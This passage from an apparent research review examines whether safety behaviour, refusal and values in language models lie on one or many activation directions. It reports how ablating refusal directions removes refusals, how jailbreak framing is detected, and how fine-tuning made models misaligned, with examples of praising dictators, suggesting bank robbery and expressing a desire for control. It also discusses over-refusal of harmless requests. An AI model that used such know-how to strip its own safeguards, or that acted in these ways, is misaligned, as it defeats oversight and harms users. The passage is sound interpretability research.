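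These numbers don't fit easily with the work on refusal. Models largely stopped refusing when Arditi and colleagues removed their direction, but removing the one Shah and colleagues found made the model very slightly safer. The axis that the harm probes agree on is therefore probably not the one that models rely on to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal would predict. Another possible reason for the difference is that Shah's team intervened in only part of the network. Either way, the two studies can't be counted as having found the same safety dimension.

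A further experiment provides evidence against harm lying on a single line. The team removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same kind of harm. The new probes averaged about 87%, when they should have done little better than guessing if harm lay on one line. In Qwen2-7B the average was about 89% both before and after the removal. The team removed each probe's own direction rather than the shared axis, but the two are so close that little of the shared axis could have remained.

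So Llama 3.1 8B has at least one more direction that separates these harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The model may not use it, but the same is true of the first direction. If the original 55 probes are evidence of how the model represents harm, the retrained ones are too.

There are also reasons to doubt that either set of probes detected harm. Shah and colleagues tested the original probes on 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school mathematics problems. The probes' combined accuracy averaged only 65%, when guessing would give 50%. For some probes, the team also listed the ten words that activated each one most strongly. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, had nine words in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Those two probes seem to have measured the same thing, but it has no obvious connection to weapons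 or theft. All 55 probes shared the same ten harmless prompts, so their similarity may come from whatever was unusual about those prompts.

### Why bad advice about cars can lead to bank robbery

Better evidence that different kinds of misbehaviour are linked comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

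Wang and colleagues produced general misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the team suspects that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

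If that is right, there should be something inside the model that all these kinds of training increase. Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for it in 2025 by taking the difference in means between a model's misaligned and well-behaved answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models better behaved. Because the direction worked in models other than the one it came from, the result suggests that separate fine-tunes converge on the same change. But the same method also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the general direction wasn't the only one.

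Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, chose the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, and steered GPT-4o with each. The feature with the strongest effect responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the well-behaved ones. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the team's tests of behaviour found no misalignment.

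A single feature that predicts and controls misconduct in general is about the strongest evidence available for a low-dimensional view. But the same search found many such features, and the team kept the ten strongest for closer study. Each of the ten could make GPT-4o misaligned, so each was sufficient in the sense that Arditi's team used for refusal. Each could also reduce misalignment in models that were already misaligned.

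The ten features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful suggestions. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single feature.

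In follow-up work in 2026, Nadaf investigated where the shared structure comes from by looking for it in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran identical answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, any difference in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four subjects and found that the resulting subspaces overlapped by about 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones.

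Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is the most complete causal test so far, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of dimensions. Nadaf chose the number of directions rather than finding it experimentally. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the experiment can't show that the directions are responsible only for the spread of that behaviour beyond the training data.

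Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far they pushed activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions. Replacing each version's top five heads with those from the original model cut the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, and all three datasets consisted of reckless advice, so some overlap was to be expected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in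 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report that fine-tuning shifts activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated ones.

Some of the evidence from inside the models has not held up. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but an abrupt internal change that earlier work had linked to it did not consistently track the models' behaviour. Misaligned models had also seemed to recover very quickly when given good training data, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. These results suggest that anyone comparing good and bad answers should first check that they differ in more than length, though they don't directly contradict the evidence for shared directions, which is of a different kind.

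### Counting the misbehaviour itself

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, counted dimensions in what models do, without looking at activations. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To summarize the 104 results they used the participation ratio,

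1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

where pₖ is the share of the variance on component k. The ratio is 8 if all eight components have equal shares and 1 if a single component has everything. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after the team shuffled the data.

The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. The second, dominated by deception, explained 9.8%, and the third, dominated by weapons, explained 4.1%. Together the three explained 91.4%, so at least four components are needed to reach the 95% threshold that Shah's team used. Both "about one and a half dimensions" and "at least four" correctly describe these data.

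Even the large first component may have little to do with how any one model works. Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average result for each dataset, so most of what remained was the difference between models. Ministral 3 14B changed a lot on nearly every behaviour, while Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed on any. This difference makes all eight behaviours rise and fall together across models, even if each model represents them separately. The component resembles a factor from questionnaire research, which also describes differences between respondents rather than how any one of them works.

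Researchers usually report emergent misalignment as a single rate, based on answers to eight open-ended questions, but fine-tuned models with identical rates can still differ substantially. In pairs of such models, scores on the behaviour where the two differed most were typically 0.28 apart, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. So a single number describes reasonably well how far a model has gone wrong, but not in what way.

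### From misbehaviour to character

Refusal and misalignment cover only a small part of what a model might value. Research on personas, the characters a model can play, covers more. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built on that work in *The Assistant Axis* to ask how many dimensions it takes to describe the whole range of characters.

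The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst and teacher to ghost and pirate, and answer 240 questions in character. They averaged the activations for each role to get one point per role, or two if the model sometimes stayed only partly in character. They then ran principal component analysis on the centred points. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that covering 70% of the variance took four components for Gemma 2 27B, eight for Qwen 3 32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B.

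The first component was almost the same in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to businesslike ones such as reviewers and consultants. The models' default assistant persona is very close to the businesslike end, but nearer the middle on the other components. Steering the models towards the businesslike end made them behave more safely, and steering them away from it made them more willing to adopt other personas.

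This may be the best explanation of why safety behaviour so often looks one-dimensional. If training a model as an assistant moves it mainly along one line, then anything that undoes the training, such as a request to play a villain or further training on bad advice, will tend to move it back along that line. The line seems to predate assistant training, since Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components in the base version of Gemma 2.

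The explanation also weakens the inference to values. A common route away from the assistant shows how the assistant differs from other characters, but not how many distinctions the model makes among the things the assistant cares about. Also, 19 components is not obviously a small number, given that the threshold was 70% and psychologists summarize the pattern of human values with two axes.

Studies of traits give lower counts than studies of roles. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that two components covered 59% of the variance among 385 trait directions. One is intellectual refinement and competence, and the other is warmth. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) describes the top three components in two small models as measuring how constrained the persona's behaviour is, how strongly it identifies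 with a culture or group, and how it writes. Refusal is at one end of the first component, which again suggests that refusing is part of a broader contrast between characters.

Persona research is the closest thing to a test of whether safety behaviour represents a model's values in general, and it gives that claim little support. When researchers compared hundreds of characters, they found between four and 19 components before accounting for even three-quarters of the variance. These figures are not counts of values, because characters also differ in other ways. A pirate differs from a doctor in vocabulary, knowledge and manner, but a kind pirate may have the same values as a kind doctor. Some of the components could describe style alone, and important differences in values could be too small to show up beside them.

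### Larger and newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to larger, proprietary or later models. Most work since then has used open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The main exception is GPT-4o, a 2024 model studied by its own developer. None of these studies examined the activations of the leading commercial models of late 2026.

Results for newer open models are mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction accounts for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and describes refusal as distributed. This is an exception to the claim that one direction controls refusal, though in only one model.

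Emergent misalignment was also weakest in the two most recent models that Domingues and colleagues tested. Gemma 4 31B hardly changed on most behaviours, but its score for deception moved 0.425 of the way to the worst possible result. Nearly all of its misalignment was deception, so it was close to one-dimensional in a different sense. Qwen3.8 27B did not become misaligned. The team suspects that their fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture, so its resistance may not be evidence of how it represents good and bad conduct.

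Going by the persona counts, larger models may need more dimensions. The smallest of the three models needed four components, the middle one eight and the largest 19. But they came from three different companies, so size may not be the reason. Running the same analysis on small and large models from one family would show whether it is.

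## The view that refusal has several dimensions that steering hides

Steering can make refusal look simpler than it is. A model might have several reasons for refusing, and steering it strongly enough along the direction for any one of them might make it refuse. Researchers who record only whether the model refused would then see the same result each time and conclude that a single direction controls refusal. Several groups have looked for structure that this kind of experiment would miss, and all of them have found more than one direction, though it is harder to say whether they have found more than one mechanism.

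### Cones of directions

Arditi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction from averages. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for one with an optimiser, which started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps. They wanted adding more of the direction to make refusal more likely, and removing it to stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

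The optimised directions were more specific to refusal than the averaged ones. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing an optimised direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, by 40% less on average than removing an averaged one. The averaged direction therefore probably includes something besides refusal.

The team then looked for whole regions of working directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every direction that you can make by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. If the basic directions are north and east, the cone is every compass bearing from north round to east. With N basic directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, it contains every

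λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. The team ruled out negative amounts because going backwards along a basic direction could weaken refusal.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The worst sampled directions performed worse in cones with more dimensions, and in the Qwen 2.5 family this decline was steeper in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

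A cone of working directions can exist even if there is only one mechanism. On a hillside that rises due north, walking north-west or north-east also takes you uphill, though only 71% as fast as walking north. These two routes are at right angles, and every bearing between them leads uphill because of the same northward slope.

The same is true in more dimensions. Five directions at right angles to each other can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with a single direction g. Every direction in the cone they form, meaning every mixture of them in positive amounts, has at least that similarity to g. So if g were the only direction that affected refusal, adding any direction in the cone would still produce refusals, though the push might need to be up to 2.2 times as large as one along g.

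Ablation is harder to explain this way. If a model's refusal signal lay entirely along g, removing a direction with a cosine of 0.45 to g would take away only a fifth of the signal (0.45² is about 0.2), and the model should usually keep refusing. But when Wollschläger's team tested their cones by ablation, many of the directions still worked. The cones are therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than if the team had only added directions. However, a single slope could explain why the worst directions in larger cones are weak, because each basic direction's share of the signal would fall from a half in two dimensions to a fifth in five.

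### A stricter test than a right angle

To find out whether directions at right angles act separately, Wollschläger's team found a refusal direction at a right angle to the averaged one and ablated each in turn. Removing either one made the other weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer examined,

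cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

where x is the model's normal activation and x₋μ is its activation when μ is ablated throughout. In other words, removing one direction leaves the other just as prominent as before.

The team found several directions that came close to meeting this standard, both with one another and with the averaged direction. All of them affected refusal more than random directions did, though each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, while combining averaged directions from different layers added nothing. The team also reduced the activation along one of the new directions by changing only the text of a prompt, so a prompt alone can move the model's activations into that part of activation space.

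These are good reasons to think that several signals contribute to refusal, but the signals could still feed into one decision. Two taps filling the same bath are independent by this standard, because turning off one doesn't change the flow from the other. But they affect whether the bath overflows only by raising the water level.

The choice of training examples also limits what the search could find. The team trained every new direction on sample refusals and answers produced by steering each model with the averaged direction, so each new direction learned to imitate the old one's effects. The team acknowledges that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The shared targets also made it unlikely that they would find directions that make a model refuse in a different way.

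Several directions can each control a behaviour even when steering needs only one. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. They found that one dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, although several distinct directions gave comparable control. They also report that the geometry of refusal depends heavily on context and can be much more complex than a single direction.

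### What safety training changes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked at what happens inside a model as it learns to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get round a model's safety training. They then compared its activations before and after, and approximated the change with a linear formula:

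activation after ≈ W × activation before + b

If the fine-tuning had only shifted every activation by the same amount, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves activations unchanged. W − I therefore describes how the change varied from prompt to prompt, and the team split it into components ordered by size.

After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the effective rank, a measure of the number of dimensions, was 1 in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and returned to 1 at the end. When the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the rank kept rising to the final layer.

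The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Smaller components responded to how a request was framed. In an example the team wrote, one reacted to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Another reacted to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. A third reacted when an imaginary scenario came with an instruction to begin the answer cheerfully.

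Removing this third component took away the model's learned ability to refuse one family of jailbreaks, but it could still refuse others. When the dominant direction was removed, the model could not refuse at all. This is some of the clearest evidence that refusal has parts, because if it had a single control, the model should not be able to lose one kind of refusal and keep the rest.

The smaller components, though, look more like ways of recognising a suspicious request than reasons for refusing it. A model that has learned to detect the word "imagine" hasn't acquired a value by doing so. Pan and colleagues suspect that the model learned spurious correlations with the wording of particular jailbreaks during safety training. Their method also measures only what this round of fine-tuning added, so it would miss any understanding of harm the model already had.

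### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao and colleagues separated recognizing harm from refusing more directly. They sorted requests into four groups by whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The most informative groups were the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's representation of a harmful request that it mistakenly accepted was closer to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the full prompt, after the fixed tokens that follow every instruction, it was closer to those of other accepted requests. The model therefore seems to represent a request's harmfulness at the first position and its own response at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

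Adding either of these directions makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting only refusals would have made them look like two versions of the same control. Their effects differed in the test described earlier, in which the model had to say whether each request could cause harm.

A model's refusal signal and its judgement of harm can also change separately without any steering. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the judgement of harm largely intact, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on that judgement. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the two directions to make models safer, which would have no purpose if they were already the same.

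Zhao's clusters might reflect how the instructions end rather than whether they are harmful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the same position, the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained the readings, apparently because the harmful and harmless instructions ended differently. The steering test is less vulnerable to this problem, because a direction that only tracked how a sentence ends would be unlikely to change a model's answer about whether baking a cake could cause harm.

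Harmfulness may itself have several dimensions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could help explain emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning might change a refusal signal shared by all subjects without changing the more specific judgements of harm. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tracked several subcategories of harm through the training of the language model Olmo. The directions for these subcategories did not merge into one, although they occupied a shared and structured space. This conflicts with the 55 nearly identical probes that Shah and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, but those probes all used the same ten harmless prompts.

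### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than danger, but most of this work treats refusal as a response to danger. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of prompts. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Two contain requests that a language model can't carry out or that treat it as a person with a body and a past. Another two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The remaining set comes from a test of over-refusal, the mistake of refusing harmless requests.

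The team studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each set of prompts, they calculated a difference in means between 32 prompts from the set and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, cosine similarities between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were the most alike, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles.

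Chance differences between small samples can't explain this spread. When the team calculated a category's direction from different sets of prompts, the versions had an average similarity of at least 0.95. The published similarities also imply that the axis closest to all 11 directions accounts for between 59% and 74% of their total squared length, so their effective rank at a 95% threshold is more than 1. If anything, the design made the directions look too similar, because ten of the 11 used the same pool of benign prompts.

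The subjects of the prompts don't explain it either. The team sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, and each of the 11 categories included many of these subjects, with politics and law appearing in all of them. The team also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the new direction, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings had little or no effect, so these results support the team's interpretation only in part.

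Joad and colleagues tested the effect of adding each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each model would refuse half of each group without steering. Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, with which Qwen refused only about half the prompts. The team concludes that refusal directions all act as one control over the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

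The team then removed a single direction derived from safety prompts. The models mostly stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes, but many of their other refusals remained. The table shows the share of prompts each model still refused in the five sets from one collection.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
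| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |

Joad and colleagues put the residual refusal rate in the first four rows at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and infer that these refusals use components that the safety direction doesn't cover. The pattern is clear in Gemma. In Llama, as many refusals remained in the safety set as in the others, so the line between safety and non-safety refusals is less obvious. The team selected these prompts because Gemma refused them, so the table doesn't show how much ablation changed the refusal rate in the other two models.

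The team used a sparse autoencoder to look for what the directions have in common. They ranked its 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on accepted benign ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each of the 11 categories. In each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. The remaining features, such as those for legal disclaimers or short replies saying that the model doesn't understand, were specific to one or a few categories. The team describes this as a shared core with a tail of specialised features.

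The size of the core is uncertain because each list has 1,000 features, while only a few features are active on any one text and each category had a limited number of prompts. Many of the listed features could therefore have been hardly ever active, and such features would tend to appear in every list. Steering provides better evidence for a core, because a much smaller group of top features also produced refusals, while random features had much weaker effects.

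### Whether a model refuses, and how

Steering Gemma with different directions changed the reason it gave for refusing. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it reply that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. With a safety direction, it said that stealing was illegal and immoral.

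To measure this, Joad and colleagues had another language model sort the steered responses by the reason they gave. In Gemma, all the refusals produced by the first of these directions cited the model's limitations, and 76% of those produced by the second treated the request as unclear. Most safety directions produced mainly ethical or legal objections. The effect was weaker in other models. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced a safety objection.

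Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions differ mainly in how the model refuses, and much less in whether it does. The style results support the first claim, at least in Gemma. The second claim depends on a measure that was very unlikely to show otherwise.

If every answer gets one of k labels, the shares of the labels must add up to 100%, so at most k − 1 of them can vary independently. With two labels, refusal and compliance, only one share can vary independently. The five labels that the team used for style allow up to four dimensions, and Gemma's responses need at least two, because the directions shifted them towards three different kinds of refusal. The effects of the same 11 directions therefore have one dimension with two labels and at least two with five.

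A two-valued score also limits what steering can detect on a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the model refuses, h its activation and v a small push. Then

p(h + v) ≈ p(h) + g · v

where g points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Any push that leans towards g makes refusal more likely, and a push at a right angle to g has almost no effect. However many quantities the model weighs in reaching its decision, this measurement can reveal only their combined direction, g.

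Measuring refusals of harmful and benign prompts separately is better than using a single refusal rate. But strong enough steering makes a model refuse everything, so every direction that works reaches 100% on both measures. Joad and colleagues made their main comparison close to that point. At a moderate strength in Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human and the direction from the over-refusal test both made the model refuse 95% of harmful prompts, but the first made it refuse 38% of benign prompts and the second 65%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical results apply only to strong steering and that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

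Two steering directions can have different effects inside a model and still produce the same behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of making a model decline a question it would otherwise have answered wrongly. One moved the model's activations towards those of real refusals, while the other produced activations dominated by the opening words of a refusal. The model's behaviour was indistinguishable in the two cases.

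In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that behaviour can't identify a unique steering direction. To a first approximation, adding a component that doesn't affect later layers leaves the output unchanged, so each direction has infinitely many equivalents. Their experiments on traits such as politeness are less convincing than the mathematics. In one case, two directions with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect, which could mean that neither had much effect.

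Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Finding many doesn't prove that refusal has that many dimensions, because some of the directions may differ only in parts that the model ignores.

Researchers can recover more information from a two-valued score by keeping the results for each prompt separate. Pan and colleagues found their specialised component because they scored each family of jailbreaks separately. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly compared several directions from one cone with repeated attempts using a single direction. With only a few attempts, the varied directions affected more prompts, which suggests that they don't all act on the same prompts. With many attempts, random variation between answers mattered more.

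The reason for a refusal may matter more to a count of values than the refusal itself. Someone who won't lend a friend money because they can't afford it differs from someone who disapproves of how the friend will spend it. If a model's stated reasons reflected how it reached its decision, the variation that Joad and colleagues describe as style would be the part most relevant to its values. Their steered answers are weak evidence that stated reasons do reflect this, since being unable to steal is an odd reason for refusing to explain how to steal, and steering seems to have supplied the reason along with the refusal.

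### How a defender of the single direction can reply

A defender of the single-direction view can accept most of these findings. Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, and never claimed that a model uses the same direction to say that it can't see an attachment. Each of the 11 directions could consist of one shared refusal signal plus traces of whatever prompted the refusal. Adding any of the directions would then make the model refuse, and the traces would affect only the wording.

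This account explains an asymmetry in Gemma. Adding any one of the 11 directions made the model refuse almost everything, but removing any one stopped no more than about 14% of refusals. This would happen if each direction were only partly aligned with a shared signal. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of categories stopped up to 81% of refusals, as expected if averaging cancels the differences between categories and leaves the shared signal. But removing a direction calculated from a selected sample of a single safety dataset stopped 76%, so mixing categories wasn't essential, and the selection of prompts may matter as much as their variety.

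The remaining non-safety refusals also have a simple explanation. If someone asks a model to translate a document but forgets to attach it, the model can't comply, whatever happens to its refusal signal. It may ask for the document, and the automatic judge that Joad and colleagues used tends to count such replies as refusals. In one example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the judge counted this as a refusal. When all three human annotators agreed, the judge's labels matched theirs on 96.3% of answers. The answers they disagreed on were often requests for clarification or partial help, which are common responses to incomplete and unsupported requests.

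Models also decline some requests they could fulfil. All three models declined at least 40% of the requests that treated them as human, although a model could easily invent a childhood or a favourite food.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is even harder to explain with a single refusal signal. Joad and colleagues calculated one direction from harmful requests that models refused and another from harmless requests that they refused, using accepted harmless requests as the baseline for both. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.10. It rose to 0.39 when they compared over-refusal with a reference direction built from other prompts, and the over-refusal direction was the less stable of the two. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reports that over-refusal needs substantially more components than refusal of harmful requests to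 cover 80% of the variance. If one signal decided both kinds of refusal, it should be present in both directions. Either it makes up only a small part of each, or models refuse harmful and harmless requests through partly different mechanisms.

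## The view that models hold many values arranged much as in people

Experiments on refusal compare requests a model declines with requests it answers. They can't show whether the model distinguishes tradition from security, or ambition from pleasure, because the prompts don't vary in those ways. Some researchers start instead from psychologists' lists of values. They look for a direction for each value in the model's activations, then check whether the directions relate to one another as the values do in people.

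There is good evidence that models represent many values separately, and that related values tend to have similar directions. This arrangement matches the human one only loosely, at least in the models tested so far. Most of these experiments can't show whether a model holds the values it represents.

### Twenty directions and a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison with Schwartz's circle. They used the 19 values in his 2012 list plus objectivity, which other researchers had added as another kind of universalism.

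They built 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses a particular value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Nearly 97% of the items came from a collection of arguments on politics, religion and other subjects, which crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The team turned an argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the value-laden answer and had a language model write the neutral one. They checked 100 of the neutral answers by hand and judged 89 valid.

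For each value, the team sampled 200 items, set aside a tenth for testing, and calculated a direction in several ways. The simplest was the difference between the mean activations on value-laden and neutral answers. Another made the same comparison using sparse autoencoder features.

The team then centred the 20 directions and calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. If the values are evenly spaced around a circle, 18° apart, the similarity should be 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The team compared the observed and predicted similarities with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs have the same order in both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

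Centring was hard to avoid with these data. People wrote nearly all the value-laden answers, while a machine wrote the neutral ones, which mostly argued against the conclusion. Without centring, every direction would have partly reflected who wrote the answer and which side it took. But because of the centring, the experiment can't show how large the differences between the values are compared with what they have in common.

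The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study.

| How the team found the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Curved path learned from the activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Average activation on value-laden answers, with no comparison | 0.22 | 0.13 |
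| Optimised on behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The directions in the last row came from an optimiser that searched for changes to the activations that made the model prefer the value-laden answer. These directions were almost unrelated to the circle, but they steered the base model almost as well as the others. They raised the share of value-laden choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 points for the four methods at the top of the table.

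This isn't evidence against the circle, because many different directions can produce the same choice, and optimisation doesn't select for the one that best reflects how the model represents a value. But a direction can therefore control behaviour well and reveal little about the concepts behind it. The same caution applies to refusal directions that researchers find by optimisation.

Within each family, larger models matched the circle better. With the difference in means, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 12 billion. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Gemma 4 31B reached 0.38, less than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

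### What a correlation of 0.51 is worth

The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so the theoretical order of the pairs accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the observed order. For the instruction-tuned model, the two best methods account for only 11% and 6%.

Some of the unexplained part must be noise, and some may be a real difference between the model and the theory. Human answers don't form a perfect circle either, so a perfect score shouldn't be expected. Abootorabi's team did not run the same calculation on human data, so it isn't clear how far the model falls short of people.

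The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for its best result, which makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. According to the appendix, the test treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. They can't be independent, because each of the 20 directions appears in 19 pairs, and one badly estimated direction would disturb all 19 similarities. The paper doesn't report a permutation test, which would avoid this problem by shuffling the names of the 20 values many times and counting how often a random order matched the circle as well as the real one.

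A deliberately harsh correction treats the 20 directions as only 20 independent observations. The p-values for the base model would then be about .02 for a correlation of 0.51 and .04 for 0.46. For the instruction-tuned model, they would be about .16 and .32. The base model's resemblance to the circle would probably remain statistically significant under a proper test, but the instruction-tuned model's might not.

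Repeated results are more reassuring than any of these p-values. The difference in means gave a positive correlation in all 14 base models tested. The two best methods on Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.45 and 0.44 on a fresh sample of items, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a reworded version of the original items. Small differences between models are less reliable, since the paper gives both 0.37 and 0.50 for the same method on Llama 3.1 8B.

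A more serious worry is that the circle came from the crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers could label an argument with several values, so the same argument can help define several directions. If they often labeled the same arguments with both "tradition" and "conformity", the directions for those values will be similar regardless of how the model represents them.

To check this, the team built a new set of items, favouring arguments with a single label. The correlations on Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and from 0.46 to 0.32. On Llama 3.1 8B they fell less, from 0.42 to 0.34 and from 0.50 to 0.43. Only about half the items in the new set had a single label, so a set without overlap might have lowered the correlations further.

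The team attributes part of the drop to the change of sample, because the score for plain average activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But those averages come from the same arguments, so overlapping labels would have raised their score too. The safest estimate of how well Qwen3.5-9B reproduces the circle is therefore closer to 0.3 than to 0.5. The directions still matched the circle better than the plain averages did.

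### Whether steering one value moves its neighbours

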